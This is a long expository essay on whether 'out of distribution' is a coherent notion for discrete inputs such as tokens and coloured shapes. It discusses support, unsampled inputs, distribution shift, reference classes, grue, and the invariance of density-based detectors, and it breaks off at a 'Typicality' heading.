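# Whether "Out of Distribution" Is a Coherent Notion for Discrete Features

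## What "out of distribution" can mean for words and objects

Machine-learning researchers call an input "out of distribution" (OOD) when it lies outside what a model learned from. The term relies on a central assumption of learning theory. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) gives the usual version, that one underlying probability distribution produces both the training data and the data on which the model has to perform. This assumption often fails in deployment, as when a self-driving car meets road conditions that its training data lacked or a medical classifier meets patients from a different population. Engineers then want to know whether the model still works (OOD generalisation) and whether software can flag the unfamiliar inputs before they do harm (OOD detection).

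Eggsyntax, a writer on the forum LessWrong, gave two cases in which "out of distribution" has a clear meaning. If a classifier trained on photographs of dog breeds is shown a cat, none of its possible answers is correct. If a model fitted to a function on positive numbers is given a negative one, it has no data to guide its output. The counterpart is less clear for a large language model, a system that learns to continue text. Such a model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. A user can hardly type a token that was absent from training, though some tokens on the list got almost no training. Any novelty would have to be in the sequence of tokens, yet new sequences seem to cause few problems. Eggsyntax defined a "fnurzle" as a pink, round, noisy, corrugated, sparkly object made of glass, and asked a model what would happen if someone dropped one in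 a living room. The model sensibly answered that it would probably shatter.

The cat is an easy case because a classifier has a list of labels, and "cat" is not on it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that most research on detection takes the phrase to mean "outside the training labels". Text generators have no such list. *AP-OOD* (2026), which proposes a detector for them, gives the example of a model that learned to summarise news articles and then receives a cooking recipe. The recipe is clearly a different kind of text, but most of its words also appear in newspapers.

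Ordinary text is also full of new strings. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) took 500 documents that people wrote after collection of the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens, had ended, and searched the Pile for every run of tokens in them. Only 5% of the two-token runs were new, but 98% of the ten-token runs and nearly all of the hundred-token runs were. On average, the longest run ending at a given position that also occurs in the Pile was less than five tokens long. Merrill and colleagues describe these documents, which were Reddit posts and scientific papers, as in-distribution for the Pile, so they must be using a standard other than whether the corpus already contains the text. In smaller corpora, shorter runs are more often new. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports that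 6% of word pairs and 31% of word triples in the test portion of Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, never occur in the training portion.

### Distributions over words and shapes

In a simple example, each picture shows one cube, sphere or cone in red, blue or green, which makes nine possible pairs of colour and shape. The training pictures contain six of them: red cube, blue cube, blue sphere, green sphere, green cone and red cone. Red sphere, blue cone and green cube never appear in training.

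Suppose a program drew these pictures by picking one of the six pairs at random, each with probability 1/6. These probabilities make up the training distribution, which is the distribution the training data come from. The pictures the program produced are a sample from it. The support of the distribution is the set of inputs with probability above zero, here the six pairs.

The joint distribution assigns a probability to each pair of colour and shape, which here is 1/6 for each of the six pairs that occur and zero for the other three. A marginal distribution covers one feature and ignores the other. Red occurs in two of the six pairs, so its marginal probability is 1/3, and the same holds for every other colour and every shape. The marginals don't show which pairs are missing. Someone who knew only the marginals and assumed that colour and shape vary independently would give the green cube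 a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, although its probability under the joint distribution is zero.

Shape and colour name are discrete features, meaning that their values are separate and have no built-in distance between them. Temperature, by contrast, is continuous. If a model trained on readings from 0 to 30 degrees receives 45, the new reading lies 15 degrees outside the range of the data, while 20.137 lies within it even if that exact reading was never recorded. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) treats support in the same way, as the range of space that a set of points covers. A cone is not between a cube and a sphere, so the three shapes do not cover a range in this sense.

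A central difficulty in language modelling, according to *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003), is that a test sentence will probably differ from every sentence in the training data. The paper calculates that specifying the joint distribution of ten consecutive words from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 10<sup>50</sup> − 1 separate numbers. For comparison, the Pile holds about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> tokens. A model of continuous variables can rely on smoothness, since nearby inputs usually call for similar outputs, but changing a single discrete value may change the output completely. Most observed sequences are also almost as far apart as they could be, if one measures distance by counting the positions at which two sequences differ.

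Their solution was the embedding, a vector of numbers that the network learns for each word. In their experiments, each vector had 30, 60 or 100 entries, while the vocabulary could have 17,000 words. Words that play similar roles should end up with similar vectors, so a network that has seen "The cat is walking in the bedroom" can give a decent probability to "A dog was running in a room", even though most of the words differ. Embeddings therefore provide a distance between words that the words themselves lack. This distance depends on the trained network, and another network may place the same words differently.

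### A new value, a new combination, a new frequency

A yellow cube contains an unseen value, because yellow occurs nowhere in the training pictures. A green cube is an unseen combination, because the training pictures include green objects and cubes but no green cubes. A test set can also differ from the training set only in how often each familiar pair appears, as when 90% of its pictures show red cubes and the other five familiar pairs share the remaining 10% equally.

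*Concepts, Properties and an Approach for Compositional Generalization* (Li, 2021) formally defines an unseen combination. An input X consists of components X<sub>1</sub> to X<sub>K</sub>. In training, P(X<sub>i</sub>) > 0 for every component, but P(X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>K</sub>) = 0 for their combination. In the test, the combination has a positive probability. In Li's example, a model that has seen a yellow moon and a red heart is tested on a yellow heart. The definition implies that the components are not independent in training, because the probability of the combination would then be a product of positive probabilities, which cannot be zero.

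It also needs someone to specify the components. Li holds that people partly choose them, within limits set by how they perceive the world, and gives the example of primary colours, which humans count as three because their eyes generally have three types of light-absorbing protein. The choice can move an input from one category to another. The yellow cube has an unseen value if colour is described by name. But if colour is described by whether a screen's red, green and blue lights are on or off, yellow is red and green on with blue off. Each of those settings occurs in the training pictures, so the same cube becomes an unseen combination. Similarly, "fnurzle" is almost certainly an unseen value as a word, but a new arrangement of familiar fragments as a string of tokens.

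### Outside the support, unsampled, or shifted

The kinds of novelty above describe how a test input relates to the training pictures. Whether an input is "out of distribution" depends on the distribution those pictures came from, which we can't determine from the pictures alone.

In the strictest sense, an input is OOD when it lies outside the support of the training distribution, where its probability is zero. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (2022) defines OOD generalisation by this condition. The program described above can draw only six pairs, and neither the green cube nor the yellow cube is among them, so both are OOD in this sense.

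A second program might give a probability of one in 10,000 to each of the three missing pairs and to a yellow cube, and split the rest evenly among the six common pairs. In about two out of three runs of 1,000 pictures, none of the four rare objects would appear, and the folder would look just like one from the first program. But the green cube would be unsampled here, because it had a positive probability and didn't appear. Bengio and colleagues treated new word sequences this way. They did not want a model to give an unseen combination of words zero probability, because such combinations are likely to occur.

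Finally, distribution shift is a difference between the training and test distributions as wholes. The 90% set has shifted a great deal, even though it contains no new kinds of picture. A common measure of shift is half the sum, over all pairs, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no pairs in common, and is 0.73 for this set.

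| Test case | Outside the support? | Unsampled? | Distribution shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One green cube (unseen combination) | Yes, if the program could draw only the six pairs | Yes, if the program could draw it and happened not to | Does not apply to a single picture |
| One yellow cube (unseen value) | Yes, if the program had no yellow | Yes, if yellow was possible but rare | Does not apply to a single picture |
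| A set with 90% red cubes (changed frequency) | No picture is | No picture is | Yes |

The last column matters because writers often apply the language of shift to single inputs. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, defines OOD as "a test example originating from a distribution different from the training data". But a red cube from the 90% set may be pixel for pixel the same picture as a red cube from training, in which case the picture can't show which set it came from. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* notes that, in general, no detection rule can perfectly separate two distributions whose supports overlap. Li adds that defining a shift takes two distributions, so the training distribution alone holds no information about it.

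*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of shift, both concerning features that do not determine the correct label. Diversity shift comes from feature values that have positive probability in only one of the two environments. Correlation shift comes from values that both environments share but whose relation to the label has changed. The paper's example of correlation shift is Colored MNIST, a set of red or green handwritten digits in which colour is closely correlated with the label in training and the correlation reverses at test time. In the world of cubes and cones, suppose the task is to name the shape. A red object is a cube half the time in training and about 98% of the time in the 90% set, so colour is a much better clue to shape in that set, although no new colour appears.

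Even the names for kinds of shift vary between papers. Yang and colleagues use "covariate shift" to mean a change in the probabilities of the inputs, including a change of style. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term for cases in which some test inputs fall in regions disjoint from the in-distribution data, and it distinguishes a reweighting of the classes from a change in the support.

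### What a claim of generalisation asserts

Suppose a company reports that its shape classifier "generalises out of distribution". If it means that the classifier handles unsampled inputs, it is claiming ordinary generalisation, and more data would help, because 100,000 pictures from the second program would include about ten green cubes. If it means inputs outside the support, a million more pictures from the first program would include none, so the classifier needs something other than more of the same data, such as a design that treats colour and shape separately. If it means that accuracy held up on the 90% set, the claim may mean very little, because a classifier that always answers "cube" scores 33% on the training distribution and 92% on that test.

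Farquhar and Gal warn in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* that the term's ambiguity may lead people to believe in progress that holds only in limited cases. This confusion is more likely with language models than with most systems, because nobody wrote the program that generated their training text. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) remarks that training on web-scale text has blurred the boundary between inside and outside the distribution. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests for language models, nonetheless reports an "OOD Robustness Score", which it describes as measuring how a model handles data not represented in its training distribution. One of its tests replaces ordinary words with others, such as "do" with "doth". Any large scrape of the web will contain Shakespeare, so "doth" is neither an unseen value nor outside the support, and a good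 score on that test is evidence of robustness to a change of style.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *At the Edge of Understanding* that truly OOD data are hard to define for a model trained on much of the internet. To try to avoid this problem, they trained a small character-level model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain essentially no misspellings. They then put single-character typos into the test stories, so that the characters were familiar but the misspelt words were new. It is at least reasonable to describe those words as "outside the support" of this model's training distribution.

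Suresh and colleagues then put typos into exam questions for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with ordinary large-scale pretraining. With typos in only 5% of the words, its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. They call these inputs OOD as well, but the web is full of misspellings. A given misspelt question may well be unsampled, and a test full of them has certainly shifted away from clean exam questions. The drop in accuracy is a serious finding about robustness to typos, even if Llama's training data contained them.

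## Arguments over whether the notion is coherent

Anyone who knows which program drew the pictures of cubes and cones can work out whether a green cube lies outside the support. Nobody has such a program for web text or street photographs, and critics have given several reasons for thinking that "out of distribution" means little or nothing there. Some of these reasons, if correct, would make the notion incoherent, which is a more serious problem than ambiguity or vagueness. People use ambiguous words like "bank" and vague words like "tall" without much trouble. A notion is incoherent if nothing can satisfy it, as with "the largest whole number", or if applying it still leads to contradictory answers after everybody has agreed on its meaning.

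### One phrase, several definitions

Published definitions of "out of distribution" (OOD) disagree about whether the same input qualifies. *Explanation Shift* (2023) calls a whole dataset OOD if its inputs follow a different distribution from the training inputs. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), researchers in machine-learning safety generally use the term for instances that do not come from the training distribution, so a single input can be OOD because of where it came from. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers count only entirely new classes, while others include changes of style, context or domain.

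A red cube from the test set with 90% red cubes belongs to an OOD dataset, and it is an OOD instance because a different program drew it. But it is not OOD if only new classes count. A claim about OOD data therefore establishes little unless it is clear which sense of OOD is meant.

Farquhar and Gal criticize "difference in distribution", the definition in *Explanation Shift*. One problem is that almost anything satisfies it. If red cubes have a probability of 16.7% in training and 16.8% in the test, the distributions differ, and the test set is OOD. A difference also doesn't show whether the model will perform worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the effect of a shift as an extra term in the model's error. Theorists can show that this term is small only by assuming that the training and deployment data are related in some way. The term can even be negative, as it is for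 the classifier that always answers "cube", which does much better on the 90% set than on the training distribution.

Farquhar and Gal put four kinds of OOD data in place of the single definition: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Each name points to a way in which the test data might stand to the training data. Read at face value, they cover cases like these:

| Kind | Pictures of shapes | Words |
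|---|---|---|
| Transformed | The training pictures with added blur | Training sentences with typos |
| Related | Photographs of red cubes and green cones | Recipes, for a model that learned from newspapers |
| Complement | Anything the program could not draw, from a green cube to a horse | Strings that the source of the training text could not produce |
| Synthetic | Pixels with random colours | Sentences that a program assembled from invented words |

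On this reading, the kinds overlap. Repainting a red cube green makes it both transformed and part of the complement. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) observes that the complement is also hard to identify for language models because their training corpora are so large.

Whether transformed data count as OOD is a question of degree. *Monitizer* (2024), which presents a tool for building and testing monitors of neural networks, divides OOD inputs into those that testers generate by distorting familiar data and those that they collect from another dataset. It adds that the distortion has to be strong enough to turn a familiar input into an OOD one, which raises the question of how many letters of a sentence someone would have to change. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) alludes in its subtitle to the sorites paradox, the puzzle about which grain of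 sand turns a pile into a heap. Its dataset contains 64 subsets of 5,000 generated images, and each image carries a level of semantic shift (a change in what it shows) and a level of covariate shift (a change in how it looks). Recording levels is a sensible way to handle vagueness, since nobody then has to decide exactly how much change makes an input OOD.

The best reply to the argument from ambiguity is that a writer can state which sense applies, and then there is one answer to whether the red cube is out of distribution. Farquhar and Gal offer a template that researchers can use to present the scope of the shift they considered. For the shapes, a useful entry would state that the training program could draw six pairs, that the test consists of the three missing pairs in equal numbers, and that the results do not cover new colours or photographs. These details matter because, according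 to *Expecting the Unexpected* (2023), detectors that do well on new classes perform inconsistently on other kinds of shift. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, complain that the best detectors already score almost perfectly on the standard benchmarks, whose datasets differ from the training data in arbitrary ways.

### What the source could produce and what the sample contains

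Even after a writer chooses a sense of "out of distribution," it may give an awkward answer. In a thought experiment from an online discussion, a model learns from a million recordings of a player pressing buttons at random for 20 minutes in a video game. Beating the first boss takes skill, so only one random game in 10<sup>100</sup> scores more than 7 points. The chance that any of the million recorded games scores above 7 is about 10<sup>−94</sup>, so in practice none does. The question is whether a game that scores 30 points is out of distribution.

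One can argue that the 30-point game is not out of distribution, because the engineers set out to learn the distribution of all random games, which includes it. One can also argue that it is out of distribution, because the model learned only from failures. If the engineers had sampled only from failures, they would almost certainly have ended up with the same kind of data and model, and the distribution of failures does not include the 30-point game.

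Both answers are correct, and they seem to contradict each other only when the distribution isn't specified. The game is unsampled relative to all random games and outside the support relative to the failures. But the example counts against the idea that support explains how a model behaves, because a probability of 10<sup>−100</sup> has no practical effect on the model. If the model got every successful game completely wrong, with a loss of 1 each time, its average loss would rise by 10<sup>−100</sup>, which no training procedure could detect.

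*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) offers a way to separate the two situations. A finite sample always covers a different region from the whole population. In the ordinary case the gap closes as the sample grows, whereas in the OOD case the sampling process itself follows a different distribution. By this test the 30-point game is in distribution, because the recordings would eventually include one, though it would take around a googol of them. A more practical test is to multiply the probability of a region by the sample size. For the second program's rare green cubes the result reaches one at 10,000 pictures, but for successful games it is only 10<sup>−94</sup> at a million recordings. When the result is far below one, the sample almost certainly contains no examples from the region, even if the region is in the support. Such regions can still matter together, and their total probability is the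 missing mass.

This works for regions but fails for single sequences. Suppose the controller has ten buttons and only one exact sequence of 100 presses beats the boss. That sequence has a probability of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, but so does every other sequence of 100 presses, including each one in the training data. The winning sequence is special because of its reward and because a skilled player would produce it on purpose, not because its probability is low. If an observer starts with a one-in-a-million chance that such a player made the recording, seeing the winning sequence raises the odds to about 10<sup>94</sup> to one in favour of the player.

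*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* includes the same comparison in its general definition of detection, which is a test of whether a single input came from the training distribution or from some member of a stated family of alternatives. The answer depends as much on the alternatives as on the training distribution. If the only alternative is the 90% set, a red cube is evidence for it even though red cubes are familiar, because a red cube is 5.4 times as likely in that set as in training.

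### Whether there is a distribution at all

All of this assumes that a training distribution exists. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes a sample's distribution as supplying a function that gives the probability of any individual observation. In *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) deny that there is a true function of this kind behind machine learning data. Their argument extends easily to the phrase "out of distribution", though they do not aim it there. An input can be outside the training distribution only if that distribution exists, and on this argument none exists outside games of chance and computer programs. The statement that a sentence or a street scene is out of distribution therefore does not refer to anything.

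Their case for the middle premise rests on a lending example. A bank wants the probability that an applicant will default, given a detailed description of that applicant. One might define the true probability as the default rate among people who fit the description in the whole population, say everyone in the country over ten years. But among millions of people, perhaps three fit, and perhaps two of them defaulted despite high incomes and otherwise favourable records. Two thirds should not be taken as the "true" default probability for such applicants, because one more who repays would lower the figure to a half, and counting over 20 years could change it again. On this view, people construct distributions from data that no distribution generated.

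The problem is worse for long texts than for the loan applicants. Merrill and colleagues found almost no hundred-token runs from new documents in the Pile, so a typical paragraph has no useful frequency, and any probability for it comes from a model. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) concedes that a mathematical characterisation of OOD data for natural language "remains elusive", and it points to synthetic data, whose distribution researchers can easily change. This fits Höltgen and Williamson's concession that a data-generating distribution can be a useful idealisation for gambling devices and pseudo-random number generators. Their argument therefore applies to the claim that a paragraph from the web is out of distribution, but not to the same claim about a green cube that a known program could not draw.

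Much of the notion still applies to the web if it is defined in terms of populations and datasets instead of distributions. The training set is then part of a specified finite population, such as all English text that people publish before 2030. An item in the population but not in the training set is unsampled, and an item not in the population is the counterpart of one "outside the support". Two datasets can still differ in their frequencies.

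Höltgen and Williamson show that a standard guarantee of learning theory also survives. Take l + k labelled items and draw l of them for training, without putting any back. Let h be the VC dimension of the classifiers under consideration, which is the largest number of items that they can label in every possible way. Provided that k is at least l and l is greater than 2/ε, the share of possible draws in which any classifier's error on the remaining items differs from its training error by more than ε is below

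9 × (2l)<sup>h</sup> / h! × e<sup>−ε²l/4</sup>.

With h = 3, ε = 0.1 and 20,000 training items, this comes to fewer than two draws in 100 million. The theorem is based on a count of possible draws and doesn't assume that they come from a distribution. It applies only to items in the population and gives no guarantee for a rigged draw.

For rigged draws they turn to a formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. For a fixed model, the average error in the sample minus the average error in the population equals

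ρ × √((N − l)/l) × σ,

where N is the size of the population, l the size of the sample, σ the standard deviation of the errors, and ρ the correlation between being in the sample and having a large error. Suppose a population holds 900 pictures, 100 for each of the nine pairs of colour and shape, and the training set consists of the 600 that show the six familiar pairs. A classifier gets all of those right and all of the others wrong. Then ρ is −1, the square root is 0.71 and σ is 0.47, so the error in the sample is 33 percentage points lower than the error in the population. Had the 600 pictures been a random selection, ρ would probably have been close to zero, and the sample would have given a fair estimate of this classifier's error. The formula thus captures what usually worries people about unfamiliar data, namely that whatever kept certain cases out of the training set also makes them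 hard.

The population view leaves out what a source could have produced but never will. It also requires speakers to specify a population, because a sentence written tomorrow is an unsampled member of all English text up to 2030 but falls outside all text up to today. Höltgen and Williamson similarly complain that people who use the word "generalisation" seldom say to which population a model should generalise. These drawbacks seem acceptable, since a speaker who can't name a population probably hasn't made a definite claim.

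*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls OOD detection "often a misnomer", because it is generally unclear which distribution to check a sample against. It proposes a more radical definition, based on how trained models perform on the sample instead of on a data distribution. This may be enough for an engineer who only wants to know when to distrust a vision system, but it makes the notion incoherent as an account of generalisation. If "in distribution" means that trained models do well on an input, then "our models generalise out of distribution" means that they do well on inputs where they do badly. The claim avoids contradiction only if it is about an individual model that outperforms the group of models used to set the standard.

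### New as a sentence, familiar as letters

A sentence that nobody has written before is new if it is described as a whole sentence, but not if it is described as individual letters. Nothing about the sentence itself makes either description the right one. If no description is better than another, it seems to follow that there is no fact about whether anything is new.

When researchers label a test out of distribution, the label can depend on which features they compare with the training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), models learn to transform short strings of letters. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPL becomes NCCY, and another moves the first letter to the end, so that NCCY becomes CCYN. The paper calls a test in distribution if its operations are identical to those in training, partially out of distribution if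 training included only part of the sequence of operations, and out of distribution if training included none of them. Its illustrations all use the string APPL, so someone who classified the illustrated tests by their letters would find nothing new in any of them.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a sharp version of the problem in the 1950s, using the invented colour word "grue". A thing is grue if it was examined before a certain date and is green, or if it was not examined before then and is blue. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they predict different colours for emeralds first examined later.

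Grue also reverses judgments about novelty. Suppose the date is tonight, and the training pictures, all collected already, include green cones but no blue ones. If somebody draws a blue cone tomorrow, we see an unseen combination. Someone who thinks in grue and bleen sees a grue cone, which is familiar because the green cones in the training pictures are also grue. If somebody draws a green cone tomorrow instead, we find it familiar, while the other person calls it a bleen cone and has never seen one.

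Goodman's own answer was that people rightly project words with a long record of successful use, and "green" has a much better record than "grue". For a machine-learning model, the encoding can rule out the grue description without any appeal to past use. A classifier that receives only pixels has no access to the date, so it gets the same input from a green cone today and a green cone tomorrow. But the same pixels contain a colour, a shape, an outline and a texture, and the encoding does not determine which of these the network will treat as a unit.

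This difficulty is closely related to the reference-class problem in statistics, which Höltgen and Williamson trace to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. A person's risk of lung cancer is supposed to be the share of similar people who get the disease. But that share changes depending on whether "similar" includes age, sex, country, smoking and diet, and with enough attributes, the only similar person left is the patient. Similarly, Merrill and colleagues found far more novelty in long runs of tokens than in short ones, so text appears more novel when it is described in finer detail. A curve that shows novelty at each length is more informative than a single judgment about whether the document is novel.

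None of this shows that the notion is incoherent. A train passenger is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the ground, but motion is still a coherent notion because everyone who uses the same frame of reference gets the same answer. Likewise, once two people agree on a training set and on a description by colour and shape, they must agree on whether the green cube is an unseen combination.

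The analogy is limited because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, whereas no rule converts a success at the level of letters into a success at the level of sentences. A researcher who can choose the description after seeing the results can therefore present almost any success as a success on new inputs, and excuse almost any failure by saying that the inputs were new. The choice needs a reason that is independent of the results, and the task can supply one. *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2020) argues that the distinctions of practical interest are semantic ones for a specified context, and criticises the habit of treating any other dataset as OOD. If the task is to recognise objects, an unknown object should count as new, but an unfamiliar camera should not. In the example of the coloured shapes, a green cube is not new in this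 sense for a model that has to name only the shape, provided that the model has learned to ignore colour. It is new for a model that has to give each pair of colour and shape its own name.

### When a rule covers the new case

That proviso leads to another objection, which is that the green cube is new but its novelty doesn't matter. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic. On their view, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, because both thoughts have the same parts, put together in the same way. If they are right, a learner who has mastered "green", "cube" and the rule for combining a colour with a shape already has everything that "green cube" requires, so the unseen combination would not be out of distribution.

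The argument too quickly draws a conclusion about the data from a claim about the learner. If the training program could not draw green cubes, their probability is zero, whatever the learner's abilities. Systematicity would show that a learner can handle an input outside the support. It can't show even this for an arbitrary neural network, since Fodor and Pylyshyn used systematicity as an objection to the networks of their day, which they thought did not guarantee it. The parts of an input must also determine the answer, and sometimes they don't. A person who knows "red" and "herring" does not thereby know what a red herring is in a detective story. Theorems about unseen combinations state conditions under which the parts do determine the answer.

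Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, go further and make the question almost entirely about the system's representation rather than the data. They hold that a system generalises outside its training distribution on a given input only if the representation it uses there is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. The representation's parts and operations must correspond to the mechanism's in a way that preserves the relations between them on every admissible input. They apply the same standard to familiar inputs, where a model that merely fits the data is also inexact, but its errors are too small to notice.

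Rocha and colleagues' main example with discrete inputs is family relations. The rule "a parent of a parent is a grandparent" holds for any people. Some models instead learn a vector for each known person and another for "parent of", and adjust them until adding the "parent of" vector to Alice's vector gives a result near Bob's. These models have no fitted vectors for the members of a new family, so they have nothing to add the "parent of" vector to, but the rule still applies. Because the new names never occurred in training, the criterion covers unseen values as well as the new arrangements of known parts that systematicity concerns. Rocha and colleagues also cite a system that learned a program from the integers 0 to 6 and then applied it correctly to integers of any size. They warn against confusing exactness with discreteness, since a network that rounds its output to a yes or a no still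 uses a boundary that it fitted to the data.

The paper's experiment with the function sin(x² + y²) shows most clearly why distance from the data can mislead. The training set had 1,200 points at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the centre, and the test points lay between 2.2 and 4. Because a sine wave repeats, 56.3% of the test points had the same answers as positions within the training range. A search over formulas recovered the function and gave those answers almost without error. A group of six neural networks did badly both on those points and on the rest, with errors of 4.43 and 4.21 respectively. The points with recoverable answers were on average farther from the training data than the others, at 1.16 against 0.82, so a detector based on distance would have flagged them more strongly.

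The example is a single function, chosen by people who knew that it repeats, and the search had the sine among its building blocks. When the researchers removed the sine, the search returned a wrong formula, although its poor fit to the training data revealed the error. What the data determine therefore depends on which hypotheses the learner can consider. Rocha and colleagues accept this and add that exact computation can't correct a wrongly encoded problem. The result still depends on a description, now through the choice of hypotheses and the encoding.

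Their own account also depends on the training data, which must pin down the right rule from among those that a model can represent. They give the example of a line with fifty teeth, like a saw. A network built from straight segments can represent this line exactly, but if the training data include only three of the teeth, the network will not reproduce the other forty-seven. Explaining the failure requires mentioning which part of the line the training data left out, which is what people normally mean by "outside the data".

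The criterion is also too strict for many purposes. Rocha and colleagues describe GraIL, a network that reasons about relations between entities, as generalising to entities and whole graphs it has never encountered, although its reasoning is approximate. This is hard to reconcile with a criterion that makes structural equivalence necessary for any generalisation. The two are consistent if "generalises" means "gives exactly the right answer wherever one tests it", and Rocha and colleagues do say that high accuracy on a particular test would not refute them. But then we can learn little from the criterion about a model that summarises unfamiliar kinds of text well 95% of the time. It's also unclear what the true mechanism behind news summaries would be. Kinship and arithmetic have one, but for most writing the idea of a single true mechanism seems open to the same doubts that Höltgen and Williamson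 raise about a single true distribution.

Even where a true rule exists, a model can do well on familiar inputs without finding it. In the experiment with the wave, a network built from sine functions fitted the training data far better than an ordinary one, but the version with the best fit was among the worst on distant points. The problem can be more extreme with discrete inputs, because a model may store the answers. A table of the six familiar pairs and a rule that treats colour and shape separately both describe every training picture correctly. They differ only on pictures missing from the table, such as the red sphere, the blue cone and the green cube.

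## What probability and geometry say about a single discrete input

When there are only nine possible pairs of colour and shape, we can tell whether a picture is new by checking its pair against a list of those in the training data. Long texts and photographs need another test. An input might count as out of distribution (OOD) because it has low probability, is atypical of its source, is missing from the sample, or lies outside the region that the training points enclose. Many detectors rely on scores of this kind, but much of the theory behind them concerns continuous data, and some of it changes or fails when features are discrete.

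### Low probability

The simplest test fits a probability distribution to the training data and flags inputs whose value under that distribution falls below a threshold. An engineer might set the threshold so that inputs above it hold 95% of the probability. For continuous data the value is a density, meaning probability per unit of length, area or volume, because any exact measurement has probability zero. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that the test can fail even if the fitted density is exactly right, because density depends on how one describes the data.

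Suppose a program draws cubes with sides between 1 and 3 cm, and the density at side length s is s/4. The density is then 0.25 at 1 cm and 0.75 at 3 cm, so the smallest cubes look the most unusual. Now describe the same cubes by their volume, s³. The change-of-variables formula gives the new density:

p<sub>f(X)</sub>(f(x)) = p<sub>X</sub>(x) × |∂f/∂x|<sup>−1</sup>.

Here f is the change of description, and the last factor corrects for how much f stretches the space around x. With several variables, this factor is the determinant of the matrix of derivatives. The derivative of s³ is 3s², so the density becomes 0.25/3 = 0.083 for the smallest cubes and 0.75/27 = 0.028 for the largest. Now the largest cubes look the most unusual. The program hasn't changed, but the probability of large cubes is spread more thinly, because going from 2.9 to 3 cm adds 2.6 cubic centimetres and going from 1 to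 1.1 cm adds only 0.3.

Le Lan and Dinh think that such a change should not affect what counts as an anomaly, since volumes can be converted back into sides without losing information. They prove that for nearly any ranking of the points, some invertible change of coordinates produces densities in that order. Another change gives every point the same density, so no point stands out. With two or more variables, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one without changing the overall distribution.

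Le Lan and Dinh argue that cameras and image-processing software also determine an input's coordinates, usually for reasons unrelated to anomalies. They are replying to the fair objection that nobody would pick such contrived coordinates, and they accept that people rarely tamper with inputs to mislead a detector.

Does the argument apply to words? The paper acknowledges that its trick is "not directly applicable for discrete input spaces". The reason takes one line to derive. If f gives every value a new name and never gives two values the same name, then f(X) = f(x) happens exactly when X = x, so

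P(f(X) = f(x)) = P(X = x).

If the program labels its pictures in German, "rot" has the same probability of 1/3 that "red" had. Discrete values have no space between them to stretch, so their probabilities need no correction factor. Once the categories are fixed, the ranking of discrete inputs by probability does not depend on their names, so the objection from coordinates does not apply.

Merging or splitting categories involves a similar choice. The probability of a merged category is the sum of its members' probabilities, so merging can change the ranking. Le Lan and Dinh point out that close inputs may count as identical or different depending on the categorisation, and they construct an image to show this. Nearly all of its 15,625 pixels are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a certain dark grey. To a human viewer, the white pixels stand out. But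 if colours take whole-number values, there are 1,000 shades of black (ten levels each of red, green and blue), so any single shade also has a probability of about one in 1,000. White is then about as common as any single shade of black, and only the grey is unusually rare. If we merge the grey and all the blacks into "dark", as a human viewer does, dark has a probability of 99.9% and white becomes the rare value.

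For text, Le Lan and Dinh list tokenisation, encoding, the choice of language, and lemmatisation, which reduces "walks" and "walked" to "walk". Lemmatisation merges values, whereas tokenisation only relabels the text if each text corresponds to exactly one token sequence. The probability of the whole text then stays the same, but the average surprise per unit depends on how the text is divided. A text with a probability of 1 in 2<sup>20</sup> has 20 bits of surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability to base 2), which is 4 bits per token over five tokens or 1 bit per letter over 20 letters. Many vocabularies also allow several token sequences for the same text, such as "unhappy" as one token or as "un" plus "happy". The probability of the text is then the sum of the probabilities of all these sequences, so using only one of them gives a probability that is too low.

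Le Lan and Dinh prefer methods that divide an input's density by its density under an explicit alternative distribution. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. They add that the ordinary low-density test is equivalent to using this ratio with a uniform alternative. In the pixel example, if the alternative is uniform over the 1,002 exact colours, a white pixel is about as probable under it as in the image, so white is no evidence of an anomaly. If the alternative is uniform over "dark" and "white", a white pixel is about 500 times as probable under it as in the image. Choosing categories for a low-probability test therefore also means implicitly guessing what unusual inputs would look like.

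### Typicality

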